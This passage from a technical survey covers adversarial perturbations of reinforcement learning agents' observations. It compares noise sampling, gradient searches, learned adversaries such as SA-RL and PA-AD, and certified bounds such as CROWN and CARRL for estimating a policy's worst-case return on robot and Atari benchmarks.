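At temperature 1 the adversary shows the worst of the five observations 99.5% of the time, so the agent's expected score under this attack is 2.03. The soft minimum of 3.60 is higher because it includes a penalty of 1.57 for departing so far from the noise distribution. The penalty for showing a bad observation grows as that observation becomes rarer. If only one draw in a thousand scored 2 and all the others scored 9, the soft minimum at temperature 1 would be 8.26, while the ordinary minimum would be 2 once any draw hit the bad case.

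This makes the soft minimum a different quantity from the worst-case value, and in some applications a more relevant one. It also behaves differently as $N$ grows. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so without clipping the ordinary minimum keeps falling towards the value under an adversary that can show any observation, and the number of draws implicitly sets the perturbation budget. The soft minimum converges instead. With few draws it is too high on average, and with a single draw it equals that draw's score. Nakanishi and colleagues describe their sampled version of the attack as biased and highly variable, particularly when harmful observations are rare under $p$.

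The experiments used 64 draws per step on four MuJoCo robots. The agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy and a $Q$ network together. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.30 for Hopper and 0.15 for the others, on rescaled coordinates. The table gives median returns over 16 training runs for agents without robust training.

| Robot | No noise | Plain Gaussian noise | Soft attack, temperature 4 | Worst of 64 draws |
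|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13,111 | 3,076 | 423 | −8 |
| Hopper | 3,278 | 1,408 | 414 | 20 |
| Walker2d | 5,588 | 4,173 | 1,848 | 384 |
| Ant | 5,379 | 645 | 162 | 87 |

Choosing among 64 draws eliminated almost all of the return, even on Walker2d, which had kept three quarters of it under plain noise. So a search that looks weak in the linear calculation can still be very damaging, at least when the noise is this large. Because the attack did not clip its draws, the noise was larger than the standard deviations suggest. On HalfCheetah, only about one Gaussian draw in 660 would fall within the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.15, so the results do not carry over to that budget.

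The same paper proves that a Bellman operator using the soft minimum is a contraction, like the exact worst-case operator, and uses it to train more robust agents. On HalfCheetah, training at temperature 4 lowered the natural return to 7,721 but raised the return under the worst of 64 draws to 2,660. On Hopper, the return under the worst of 64 draws was only 568, compared with 1,416 for a rival method that penalises changes in the policy's actions. Some loss was to be expected, because the worst of 64 draws is a harsher attack than the one used in training. Nakanishi and colleagues warn that sampling may not find the worst cases when observations are as large as images, and they call the method unsuitable where cyberattacks are a concern.

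### Following the gradient instead

Random draws ignore the slope of the score. A program can compute this slope by backpropagation, the method that also trains neural networks, running backwards from $Q$ through the action to the observation. Projected gradient descent starts at a random point in the perturbation set and repeats the step

$$\hat{s} \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{B(s)}\big[\hat{s} - \eta\,\nabla_{\hat{s}}\, Q(s,\pi(\hat{s}))\big]$$

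where $\eta$ is the step size and the projection returns any point that has left $B(s)$ to the nearest point inside. The first argument of $Q$ stays at the true state throughout.

For the linear score under an $\ell_2$ budget, one sufficiently large gradient step from the true observation finds the worst perturbation exactly, whatever the dimension. Each step needs a forward pass through the networks and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Five steps, the number that Nakanishi and colleagues used in training, therefore take about as much compute as 15 random draws. In the linear calculation, 15 draws achieve 42% of the worst drop with 17 coordinates and 2% with an image, even before projection. With equal compute, gradient steps therefore do much better than sampling wherever the score is smooth, and their advantage grows with the dimension.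 Sampling may still take less wall-clock time, since 64 draws fit into one batch and the gradient steps must run one after another.

A gradient search can get stuck in a local minimum, so it helps to combine the two approaches by running a few gradient steps from each of several random starting points. Random draws, unlike backpropagation, still work if the search can only query the policy or if the policy includes a step that cannot be differentiated.

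Nakanishi and colleagues also tested their standard agents with $\ell_\infty$ budgets. They drew uniform noise once per step rather than choosing the most damaging of many draws, so their comparison with a gradient search does not equalise computation. On HalfCheetah, with a budget of 0.15, the return was 4,548 under uniform noise and 770 under the gradient search. On Hopper, with a budget of 0.075, the return was 3,278 without noise, 3,291 with uniform noise and 3,237 under the gradient search, but 1,840 under an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. The first three results alone would suggest an extremely robust policy. More draws or gradient steps would probably not have lowered the return as far as the trained adversary did, because both searches minimise the ordinary $Q$, whereas the adversary is trained to reduce the return over the whole episode.

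Gradients need a different target when the agent chooses among a few discrete actions. A DQN agent's action stays the same as the observation shifts and then switches abruptly, so $Q(s,\pi(\hat{s}))$ is flat almost everywhere and its gradient is zero. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, faced this problem with an agent that picks the channel, power and modulation of a radio link to avoid three jammers. Its sensors measure the jamming power with a bounded error. The method does not look for the worst case by sampling. From a random start it takes 20 projected gradient steps to increase the gap

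$$\max_{a\neq a^*} Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*)$$

where $a^*$ is the best action for the true observation. Once the gap is positive, the agent switches to another action.

Both terms use the perturbed observation, so the search looks for a changed decision and not for the lowest value in the true state. The two can be far apart, as the paper's own results suggest. With perfect sensing, the agent trained on these perturbations matched the ordinary agent's choices only 66.7% of the time, yet its throughput was just 3.11% lower. A third of the decisions had changed at little cost. (An agent could also lose a great deal through one changed decision in the wrong place.)

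The final tests did use sampling, but only to imitate sensor noise. Zhao and colleagues ran each agent 200 times with random errors, up to and beyond the limit assumed in training. At twice that limit, the ordinary agent made the same choice as it did with perfect sensing only 42.2% of the time. In some runs the errors increased throughput, because the trained policy was imperfect. The spread of results over the 200 runs shows the effect of ordinary sensor error, but the lowest result is not the worst case that the training method was designed for.

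Langevin dynamics adds fresh Gaussian noise to every gradient step:

$$\hat{s} \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{B(s)}\big[\hat{s} - \eta\,\nabla_{\hat{s}} f(\hat{s}) + \sqrt{2\eta\alpha}\;\xi\big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

Here $f$ is the quantity the search minimises. The noise can move the search out of a shallow local minimum. It also lets attacks that try to maximise the change in action probabilities start from the true observation. The change there is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and a gradient search without noise would never move. Nakanishi and colleagues used five gradient steps of Langevin dynamics for this purpose when they trained their rival method.

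Each noisy step takes about as much computation as a plain gradient step, so the comparison with random draws at equal computation hardly changes. For a linear score, the noise makes the search slightly worse because it keeps moving it away from the worst point. The method is also closely related to the soft minimum. With enough small steps, Langevin dynamics samples each observation with a probability proportional to $\exp(-f(\hat{s})/\alpha)$. If $f$ is the score $Q(s,\pi(\hat{s}))$, this is exactly the soft adversary's distribution for uniform noise over $B(s)$. Nakanishi and colleagues considered such methods for their attack but chose the 64 parallel draws, because a chain of steps needs many network evaluations to produce a single sample.

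### Perturbations that build up over time

Independent noise at every step is a poor model of a sensor that drifts or an attacker who wants to avoid sudden jumps. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study temporally coupled perturbations, in which each shift $p_t$ must stay close to the one before:

$$\|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar{\epsilon}_t, \qquad \bar{\epsilon}_t = \bar{\epsilon}_{t-1} + \alpha\|p_{t-1}\|$$

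In this formula $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the permitted change grows, not a temperature. Independent draws break such a rule almost at once, because two independent noise vectors of length $\epsilon$ are typically about $1.4\epsilon$ apart. To follow the rule, a sampler would have to draw each shift close to the previous one, and the best shift now would depend on which shifts it makes possible later.

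The limit never tightens, so it matters mainly at the start. If every shift must also stay within a fixed budget of 0.1, with $\bar{\epsilon}$ starting at 0.02 and $\alpha = 0.1$, an attacker who always pushes in the same direction reaches the full budget at the fourth step. By step 21, the permitted change exceeds 0.2, the width of the whole ball, so the coupling adds no further restriction.

Xu and colleagues' agents must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. To find the worst case, the method bounds the actions that perturbations could cause and takes the worst action in that range, rather than sampling. The appendix also gives a projected gradient search like the one above. In the published equations, the definition of the worst-case cost correctly takes the highest cost over the possible actions, but the training target takes the lowest, so an implementation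 that followed the training target would learn the best case.

The experiments include purely random perturbations as a baseline, and the results show how little these can reveal about a policy's worst case. The table gives the average safety cost of agents without robust training, where higher is worse. Ball and Car are simulated robots that must either follow a circle or run between safety boundaries.

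| Task | No attack | Random | Search for highest cost | Temporally coupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 7.78 | 7.16 | 76.36 | 75.44 |
| Ball-Run | 4.55 | 5.20 | 10.59 | 241.54 |
| Car-Circle | 0.18 | 0.22 | 25.58 | 2.72 |
| Car-Run | 0.00 | 54.52 | 282 | 30.78 |

In three of the four tasks, random perturbations left the cost almost unchanged, while one of the targeted attacks raised it to more than nine times its normal level. In Car-Run, random perturbations did more harm than the coupled attack, which is designed to lower the reward as well as raise the cost.

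Xu and colleagues hold all the attacks to the same $\ell_\infty$ budget, so coupling only restricts which perturbations the attacker can choose. The true worst-case cost with coupling therefore cannot exceed the true worst-case cost without it. In Ball-Run, the coupled attack reached a cost of 241.54 and the uncoupled search reached only 10.59, so the uncoupled search missed higher-cost perturbations within its budget.

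The coupled attack also missed some perturbations that give lower returns. Against the agent trained with TCRL in Car-Run, it raised the reward from 760 to 900 and the safety cost by only 0.18. The adversary can always leave the observations unchanged, so the worst-case reward is at most 760. Xu and colleagues take such results as a sign of the agent's robustness, since its cautious policy gives up reward under normal conditions. But an attack that raises the reward has failed as a search for the worst case, and its result is little evidence of how far the return could fall.

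## Training an adversary to find the worst case

Noise sampling and gradient searches usually score each perturbation with an ordinary $Q$ function, which estimates future reward as if every later observation will be correct. An adversary that plans ahead has to learn from whole episodes, as reinforcement learning agents do. A tester can freeze the policy, train a second agent to control the policy's observations, and reward that agent whenever the policy loses reward.

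### The adversary's decision process

A fixed policy and its environment together form a Markov decision process for the adversary, as the exact calculation already assumed. Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2020 with a lemma that spells out the new process. It keeps the states and the discount factor of the original task. Its actions are observations, because all the adversary can do in state $s$ is show the agent some $\hat{s}$. Its transition probabilities combine the policy's response to $\hat{s}$ with the environment's response to the resulting action:

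$$\hat{p}(s'|s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a)$$

The adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed:

$$\hat{R}(s,\hat{s},s') = -\,\frac{\sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a)}$$

The fraction is the average reward over the actions that may lead from $s$ to $s'$, with each action's reward weighted by the probability that the action caused the transition. If the adversary chooses an observation outside $B(s)$, it receives a constant reward $C$, which is so negative that no later gain could make up for it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, any $C$ below $-199\,R_{\max}$ is enough.

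In the two-state task, an agent in L that observes L picks the correct action and earns 1, so the adversary gets −1. If the adversary reports R instead, both get 0. The next state is random either way, so the best adversary always lies, and its total is 0. If it may lie only in L, its best totals are −4.5 starting from L and −5.5 starting from R. These totals are the worst-case values from the exact calculation with the signs reversed, and by the lemma the same match holds in any task.

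### Learning the attack by trial and error

Hopper has too many states for an exact solution, but reinforcement learning can find good policies without one. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network as the adversary, using PPO. The method is now usually called SA-RL. At each step of a training run:

1. The adversary network reads the true state $s$ and outputs a shift $\Delta$.
2. The program clips every coordinate of $\Delta$ to the budget and shows the agent $\hat{s} = s + \Delta$.
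3. The frozen policy picks an action, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
4. The program records $s$, $\Delta$, $-r$ and $s'$ as one step of the adversary's experience.

After each batch of steps, PPO updates the adversary but not the policy. Clipping makes the penalty $C$ unnecessary. The method needs no gradients from the policy, so it also works when the tester can run the policy but not inspect its internals.

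The outcome depends heavily on PPO's settings, such as its learning rates. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 100 to 200 adversaries against each agent and reported the lowest return, averaged over 50 episodes. On Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 observation coordinates, an ordinary PPO agent earned 5,687 with correct observations. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to 268 and the trained adversary to −872. On HalfCheetah, the three returns were 7,117, 489 and −660. The negative returns mean that the trained adversary made both robots run backwards. A tester who had seen only the earlier attack, which brought them almost to a standstill, could easily have taken that for the worst possible outcome.

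### Training only a Q network

That earlier attack was Robust Sarsa, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. Instead of training an adversary, it learns the $Q$ function of the fixed policy. It uses Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns $Q$ from recorded steps of the policy's behaviour, and also trains the network so that small changes in its input do not cause large changes in its output. The attack then uses gradient steps to search for the allowed observation that leads the policy to the action with the lowest $Q$.

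A $Q$ network trained for the attack guides it much better than the critic from the agent's own training. On Ant, the agent's return was 4,934 under an attack guided by that critic, only slightly below the 5,261 under random noise. On HalfCheetah, the critic-guided attack was weaker than random noise, with a return of 5,761 compared with 5,486.

But even with a perfect $Q$ function, an attack that minimises $Q$ can miss the worst case. Suppose an agent has to choose between two roads. The left road leads to a junction where the correct turn is worth 10 and the wrong turn is worth 0, and the adversary can make the agent take the wrong turn. The right road is always worth 5. Because $Q$ is calculated with correct observations after the current step, its value for going left is 10, so the attack sends the agent right, and the agent earns 5. The worst adversary lets the agent go left and deceives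 it at the junction, where it earns 0.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) use a similar task in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* to prove that three kinds of attack can miss the worst case: those that minimise $Q$, those that make the best action less likely, and those that change the action probabilities as much as possible. All three choose each perturbation without planning the next one.

### Choosing the harmful action first

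SA-RL plans ahead, but its adversary has to output a whole observation. That means 11 numbers for Hopper and 28,224 for Atari, where the agent usually sees the last four frames together. The adversary's first shifts are more or less random, and they harm an image-based agent so little that the adversary gets hardly any signal about which ones to repeat.

The method that Sun and colleagues propose, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), splits the job in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, reads the true state and names a target action $\hat{a}$. An "actor", which involves no reinforcement learning, then looks for an allowed observation that makes the policy take that action. For a policy that always picks its highest-scoring action, it solves

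$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{x \in B(s)} \Big[\pi(\hat{a}|x) - \max_{a \neq \hat{a}} \pi(a|x)\Big]$$

where $\pi(a|x)$ is the score the network gives to action $a$ when it observes $x$. The director has to choose among at most 18 joystick actions instead of setting 28,224 numbers. If no perturbation within the budget can produce the target action, the agent does something else, and the director learns from the resulting reward that the target was a poor choice. For robots, the director names a motor command and the actor brings the policy's output as close to it as it can.

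For a stochastic policy, the director instead chooses a direction in which to change the action probabilities, and the actor moves them as far in that direction as the budget allows. In principle, considering only these largest changes does not exclude the worst case. If the probabilities in one state move along a straight line while the rest of the policy stays the same, the policy's value either only rises or only falls, so its lowest value is at an end of the line.

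Sun and colleagues prove that a perfect director and a perfect actor together form an optimal adversary. In most of their experiments, however, the actor takes a single gradient step, so it is far from perfect. It also needs access to the policy network, whereas SA-RL does not.

### How much damage random noise misses

The table gives DQN agents' average scores over 1,000 episodes. The random attack moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down at random. The fourth column gives the lowest score among four attacks that choose each perturbation without planning ahead.

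| Game | Correct | Random | Best attack without planning | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 1,650 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 221 | 26 | 202 | 0 |

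In Pong, the agent lost no points under random noise but lost every point under PA-AD with the same budget. In every game, SA-RL was barely more effective than random noise, although it trained for as many steps as PA-AD.

The budgets ranged from 0.0002 to 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The largest is about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level scale, so rounding each pixel to a whole level would erase these perturbations. An attacker would have to change the pixel values after the program has converted the image to the 0-to-1 scale, so the results are better evidence about the network than about attacks through a camera.

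The robots' budgets are larger, from 0.05 for Walker2d to 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. These are average returns over 50 episodes for ordinary PPO agents:

| Robot | Correct | Random | Largest change in action | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
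| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The loss from random noise was 40% of the largest known loss on Walker2d, 35% on Hopper, 21% on HalfCheetah and only 5% on Ant, which has by far the most coordinates. These tests drew the noise once per step. Picking the most harmful of many draws would have done more damage, but the linear calculation for noise sampling suggests the gain shrinks as the number of coordinates grows.

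PA-AD found the lowest return on three of the four robots. SA-RL found a lower return than PA-AD on HalfCheetah, so PA-AD's proof of optimality does not guarantee the lowest result in practice. If resources allow, it is better to run both and keep the lower return.

### Why incomplete training flatters the policy

The agent's expected return under a trained adversary is an upper bound on its worst-case value, as it is under any other attack. Training the adversary further can lower this bound towards the worst-case value, but stopping early leaves it too high.

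In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and the lowest possible return is −200. Sun and colleagues used PA-AD to attack a DQN agent on this task and reduced its return to −199.45, so the agent's worst-case value must lie between −200 and −199.45. After the same number of training steps, SA-RL had only reduced the return to −128. The rewards hardly vary from step to step, so an adversary that starts from random shifts to the observations has little to learn from.

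Nobody knows the true minimum for robot tasks, but changing only the training algorithm's settings can greatly change the estimate. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL adversaries against the Walker2d agent with 216 combinations of settings. Only one combination brought the return below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, compared with a natural value of 4,472. A tester who trained one adversary with arbitrary settings would probably have concluded that the policy was almost immune to attack. About a tenth of the PA-AD settings brought the return down to between 500 and 1,000, and another tenth to between 1,000 and 2,000. PA-AD has an early advantage because its actor changes the policy's behaviour as much as it can from the first step.

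An incompletely trained adversary can also distort comparisons between policies. Zhang and colleagues trained one HalfCheetah agent with a penalty on changes in its actions and another with a learned adversary. Under SA-RL, the first earned 3,028 and the second 5,058. PA-AD reduced these returns to 2,512 and 2,576, which narrowed the gap from about 2,000 to 64. On Ant, the agent trained with the penalty earned 2,511 under SA-RL, more than half of its natural return of 4,292, but −1,296 under PA-AD.

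Sampling also causes a small error in the other direction. The guarantee applies to the expected return, but testers average each adversary's return over a limited number of episodes and then pick the lowest average. On Ant under SA-RL, the return had a standard deviation of 436 across episodes, so an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 62. If 100 adversaries were equally strong, the lowest of their averages would be about 155 too low by chance. Rerunning the selected adversary on new episodes removes this bias.

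### Environment steps

SA-RL and PA-AD need similar amounts of experience to train one adversary. Sun and colleagues trained each for 2 million environment steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and for 5 million on Ant. For Atari, they used 5 million frames against DQN agents and 10 million against agents trained with A2C. On one graphics card, training an adversary for Ant took 4.88 hours with SA-RL and 3.76 hours with PA-AD.

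Searching for good settings multiplies the amount of training. At 2 million steps each, the 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries for one agent take 200 to 400 million steps to train, while Zhang and colleagues trained the Hopper agent itself in 2 million. The robot results for PA-AD come from the best of 50 adversaries, which together took about 100 million steps. Trying all 216 SA-RL settings on Walker2d, at 1.92 hours each, would take about 17 days on one graphics card.

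Robust Sarsa needs much less data, only enough runs of the unattacked policy to fit a $Q$ network. Zhang and colleagues trained 30 such networks per agent with different settings, but the policy never changes, so one set of recorded runs could in principle serve them all. The attack then requires gradient steps at every time step of the test.

### A running estimate during training

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, trains the agent and an SA-RL adversary in turns. It updates the agent on a batch of steps while the adversary stays fixed, then freezes the agent and updates the adversary on another batch. The agent's average return in the second batch is a running estimate of its worst-case value and requires no extra sampling.

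Such an estimate comes from an adversary that is updated only once for each update of the agent, so the adversary is usually far from fully trained. The estimate also describes the policy during training, when PPO agents add random variation to their actions, while the tests on robots use the policy without this variation. It can also go out of date quickly as training continues. Zhang and colleagues used Robust Sarsa to attack saved copies of one Hopper agent. The agent's return under attack fell from 3,181 four fifths of the way through training to 2,244 at the end, while its return without an attack fell only from 3,569 to 3,291.

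Alternating training takes more steps than ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues used 5 million steps for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, where ordinary PPO used 2 million, and they used 10 million for Ant. Some of these agents had a memory of earlier observations. The lemma does not cover such agents, so the adversaries that tested them also had a memory.

PA-ATLA, the version by Sun and colleagues, uses a PA-AD adversary instead. In the table, new adversaries attack the finished agents from both methods.

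| Robot | ATLA agent under SA-RL | ATLA agent under PA-AD | PA-ATLA agent under SA-RL | PA-ATLA agent under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,058 | 2,576 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 220 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

An agent adapts to the kind of adversary it meets in training. The ATLA agent for Ant, trained against SA-RL, scored 3,765 under SA-RL but 220 under PA-AD. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent, trained against PA-AD, did worse under SA-RL than under PA-AD, although PA-AD is the stronger attack on ordinary Hopper agents. An estimate from the training adversary is therefore likely to be too high even after long training, so a sound test needs at least one attack of a different kind.

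### Attacks that hold back

An adversary at full strength can leave an agent in training with so little reward that it stops learning. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the strength to the situation. Their attack has to leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between natural and worst-case value within the agent's reach:

$$\text{value under attack} \;\ge\; \text{worst-case value} + \alpha\,(\text{natural value} - \text{worst-case value})$$

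If the natural value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the attack must leave a value of at least 68. The formal definition concerns the best policy an agent could adopt against the attack. The neural-network version replaces that policy with a reference policy that lags behind the agent during training.

A gradient search determines the direction of each perturbation. A critic then predicts the return for 40 possible sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and the program picks the largest size whose predicted return is above the required level. For example, an agent would get a smaller perturbation when crossing a narrow bridge than when in an open field.

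Schott and colleagues first tested this on a fixed HalfCheetah policy, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3 per step. Lower values of $\alpha$ led to larger perturbations and lower returns, and as $\alpha$ approached 1 the return approached its natural value. Every perturbation stayed within the budget, so the expected return under the attack is still an upper estimate of the worst-case value, but a deliberately loose one for any $\alpha$ above 0. In the example above, a tester who took 68 as the worst-case value would miss most of the possible damage.

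Solving the inequality for the worst-case value would not give a reliable correction, because the attack only has to stay above the limit, by an unknown margin, and the limit itself depends on a critic's predictions. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the calculation would also multiply any error in the measured return by 2.5. The method trains another critic to predict the return under a constant attack at full strength, which is closer to the worst-case value. But this critic covers only perturbations along the direction that the gradient search supplies, and its predictions, like any neural network's, can be too high or too low.

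The best training results came from using a nominal budget of 0.3 but occasionally allowing perturbations of up to 0.5. Returns recorded during that training are upper estimates of the worst-case value for a budget of 0.5. They may be lower than the worst-case value for 0.3, because some perturbations exceeded that limit.

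## Bounding the neural network's outputs

An adversary gives only an upper estimate of the policy's worst-case value, however well it is trained. A lower bound must hold for every allowed observation, including those no search has tried. Given a network's weights and a perturbation set, a computer can calculate a range that must contain each of the network's outputs.

Finding the exact range of outputs is an NP-complete problem for ReLU networks, a very common kind. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) describes this as too slow for many robots that must decide in real time. Convex relaxation is faster. It replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger set of a simpler shape, so its ranges are always valid but usually too wide.

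### Passing intervals through the layers

A ReLU network alternates between two operations. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, $z = Wx + b$, and each ReLU unit then turns its sum into $\max(z,0)$. Interval bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest value that every number in the network can take. It starts with the box of allowed observations, in which each coordinate has an interval of half-width $\epsilon$ around its true value. If $c$ and $r$ are the centres and half-widths of the intervals entering a linear layer, the intervals leaving it have

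$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The ReLU units raise any negative endpoint to zero, and the next layer starts from the result. At the last layer of a DQN, this gives an interval for the $Q$ value of every action. The whole calculation takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network.

The intervals are often too wide because the method treats each number as if it could vary independently of the others. Suppose two identical ReLU units receive the same input $x$, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0. If $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so does each unit's value, and the interval method gives the output a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it pairs the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of the other. In a real network many units respond to the same inputs, and the excess width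 can grow from layer to layer.

### Replacing each unit with straight lines

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids much of this by keeping track of how each unit depends on the observation. A unit whose input is certain to be positive simply passes it on, and one whose input is certain to be negative outputs 0. If the input can have either sign, with a lowest value $l < 0$ and a highest value $u > 0$, CROWN encloses the unit between two straight lines:

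$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(z,0) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

It then works backwards from the output. For a lower bound on $Q$, it replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line. The output is now bounded by a linear function of the previous layer. Repeating this leads back to the observation $x$:

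$$Q(x,a) \;\ge\; A\cdot x + k \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } B(s)$$

A linear function with weights $A$ and constant $k$ is easy to minimise over a box centred on $s$. If coordinate $i$ can shift by up to $\epsilon_i$ in either direction, the minimum is $A\cdot s + k - \sum_i \epsilon_i |A_i|$.

In the subtraction example, both units are certain to be positive, so the bound is $x - x$, which is exactly 0. The bound loses accuracy only when a unit's sign is uncertain. For $x$ between −1 and 1, interval bounds give a range of −1 to 1, while linear bounds with a slope of 1/2 give −0.5 to 0.5.

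Fast-Lin, CROWN's predecessor, always gives a unit's upper and lower lines the same slope. For a unit with an input between −1 and 1, the lower line reaches −0.5, although a ReLU unit never outputs a negative number. CROWN can set the lower line's slope to 0, which gives the correct minimum. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) cites tests on small networks in which Fast-Lin ran 33 to 14,000 times faster than exact methods, with bounds within 10% of the true ones.

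### From ranges to actions

A DQN agent takes the action with the highest score, so these ranges limit what an adversary can make it do. Suppose the score over all allowed observations lies between 4 and 6 for action A, between 5 and 7 for B, and between 1 and 3 for C. No allowed perturbation can make the agent choose C, because C scores at most 3 and B scores at least 5, so the reachable action set contains at most A and B. If only one action remains, the agent's choice in that state is certified, meaning that no adversary within the budget can change it.

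The choice may stay the same even when the ranges overlap. B's score might exceed A's by 1 at every observation, but ranges computed separately for each score would not show this, as with the two ReLU units. Directly bounding the difference between the two scores avoids this problem.

RADIAL, a 2021 training method, uses such ranges to train the agent. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) describes two versions of RADIAL's loss function. One minimises a strict upper bound on the ordinary training loss under attack. The other penalises overlap between the actions' ranges and works better in practice.

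### Choosing the action with the best lower bound

A tester can centre the box on the true state, but an agent under attack sees only the observation. CARRL (certified adversarial robustness for deep reinforcement learning), introduced by Lütjens and colleagues, therefore centres the box on the observation. If the adversary can shift each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$, the true state must lie within $\epsilon$ of the observation in each coordinate. For each action, CARRL computes a lower bound on $Q$ over all these possible states, and the agent takes the action with the highest bound. For example, driving straight might be worth 0.9 if the observation is correct but −0.2 if a pedestrian is slightly closer than observed, while turning is worth 0.7 in both cases. DQN would drive straight because it compares the actions' values only at the observation, whereas CARRL would turn because turning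 has the higher lower bound.

CARRL works on top of a trained DQN and needs no retraining. Everett and colleagues found that computing the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds for a DQN that balances a pole on a cart, and from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds for a larger network that steers a vehicle around another moving agent.

On the pole-balancing task, where the highest possible reward is 200, an attack with a budget of 0.075 reduced the DQN's average reward to 105. CARRL with an assumed budget of 0.1 restored the average to 200. In the steering task, assuming a budget of up to about 0.1 reduced collisions and raised the reward under attack, but above about 0.2 the reward dropped sharply. At 2.0 the vehicle drove away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Some of this caution comes from loose bounds. In one case with a large budget, the lowest $Q$ value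 that exhaustive sampling found for an action was 0.3, but the guaranteed lower bound was 0.16. At budgets below 0.1, however, tighter bounds from linear programming led to the same action more than 99% of the time.

The recovered rewards are upper estimates of CARRL's worst-case value, and probably loose ones. The attack took a single gradient step and aimed to fool the ordinary DQN, not the CARRL agent that the experiment was testing. A further test on Pong gave the defence even more help. The adversary always moved the ball downwards on the screen, by up to seven pixels, and CARRL considered only upward corrections. (With so few possibilities, it could evaluate the network on each one and needed no relaxation.)

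Everett and colleagues also derive a certificate for each decision. If $Q_u$ and $Q_l$ are the upper and lower bounds on $Q$ over the possible true states, then

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_{\text{CARRL}}) \;\le\; \max_a Q_u(\hat{s},a) - Q_l(\hat{s},a_{\text{CARRL}})$$

The left side is the agent's loss from not knowing the true state $s$. If the network has learned the optimal $Q$ function perfectly and the right side never exceeds some gap $g$, the loss over a whole episode is at most $g/(1-\gamma)$, whatever the adversary does. This gives a valid but weak lower bound on worst-case value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a gap of 0.05 allows a loss of 5, although the return in the steering task cannot exceed 1. The assumption that the network has learned $Q$ perfectly is also doubtful, since trained networks only approximate it. An error of up to $\beta$ in the network's values adds $2\beta$ to the gap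 at every step.

### Sensors with Gaussian errors

Gaussian errors have no maximum size, so covering all of them would require an infinite budget. Everett and colleagues suggest taking the sensor's standard deviation $\sigma$ from its data sheet and setting the budget at $2\sigma$ to account for the worst case with 95% confidence.

That 95% applies to one reading of one coordinate. If the errors are independent, all four coordinates of the pole-balancing task stay within $2\sigma$ at a given step only 83% of the time, and all 11 of Hopper's only 60%. Even a single coordinate has less than a 1% chance of staying within $2\sigma$ for 100 steps in a row. Covering 11 coordinates for 100 steps with 95% confidence would require a budget of about $4.1\sigma$, and CARRL tends to become overcautious as its budget grows. The rule also does not account for sensors that drift or attackers who can cause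 errors larger than the sensor's normal ones.

### The adversary's minimisation and the agent's

An adversary knows the true state and searches over observations. An agent knows the observation and has to consider different true states. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, put both searches into one algorithm:

$$\text{adversary:}\quad \nu(s) = \arg\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} Q\big(s,\pi(\hat{s})\big)$$

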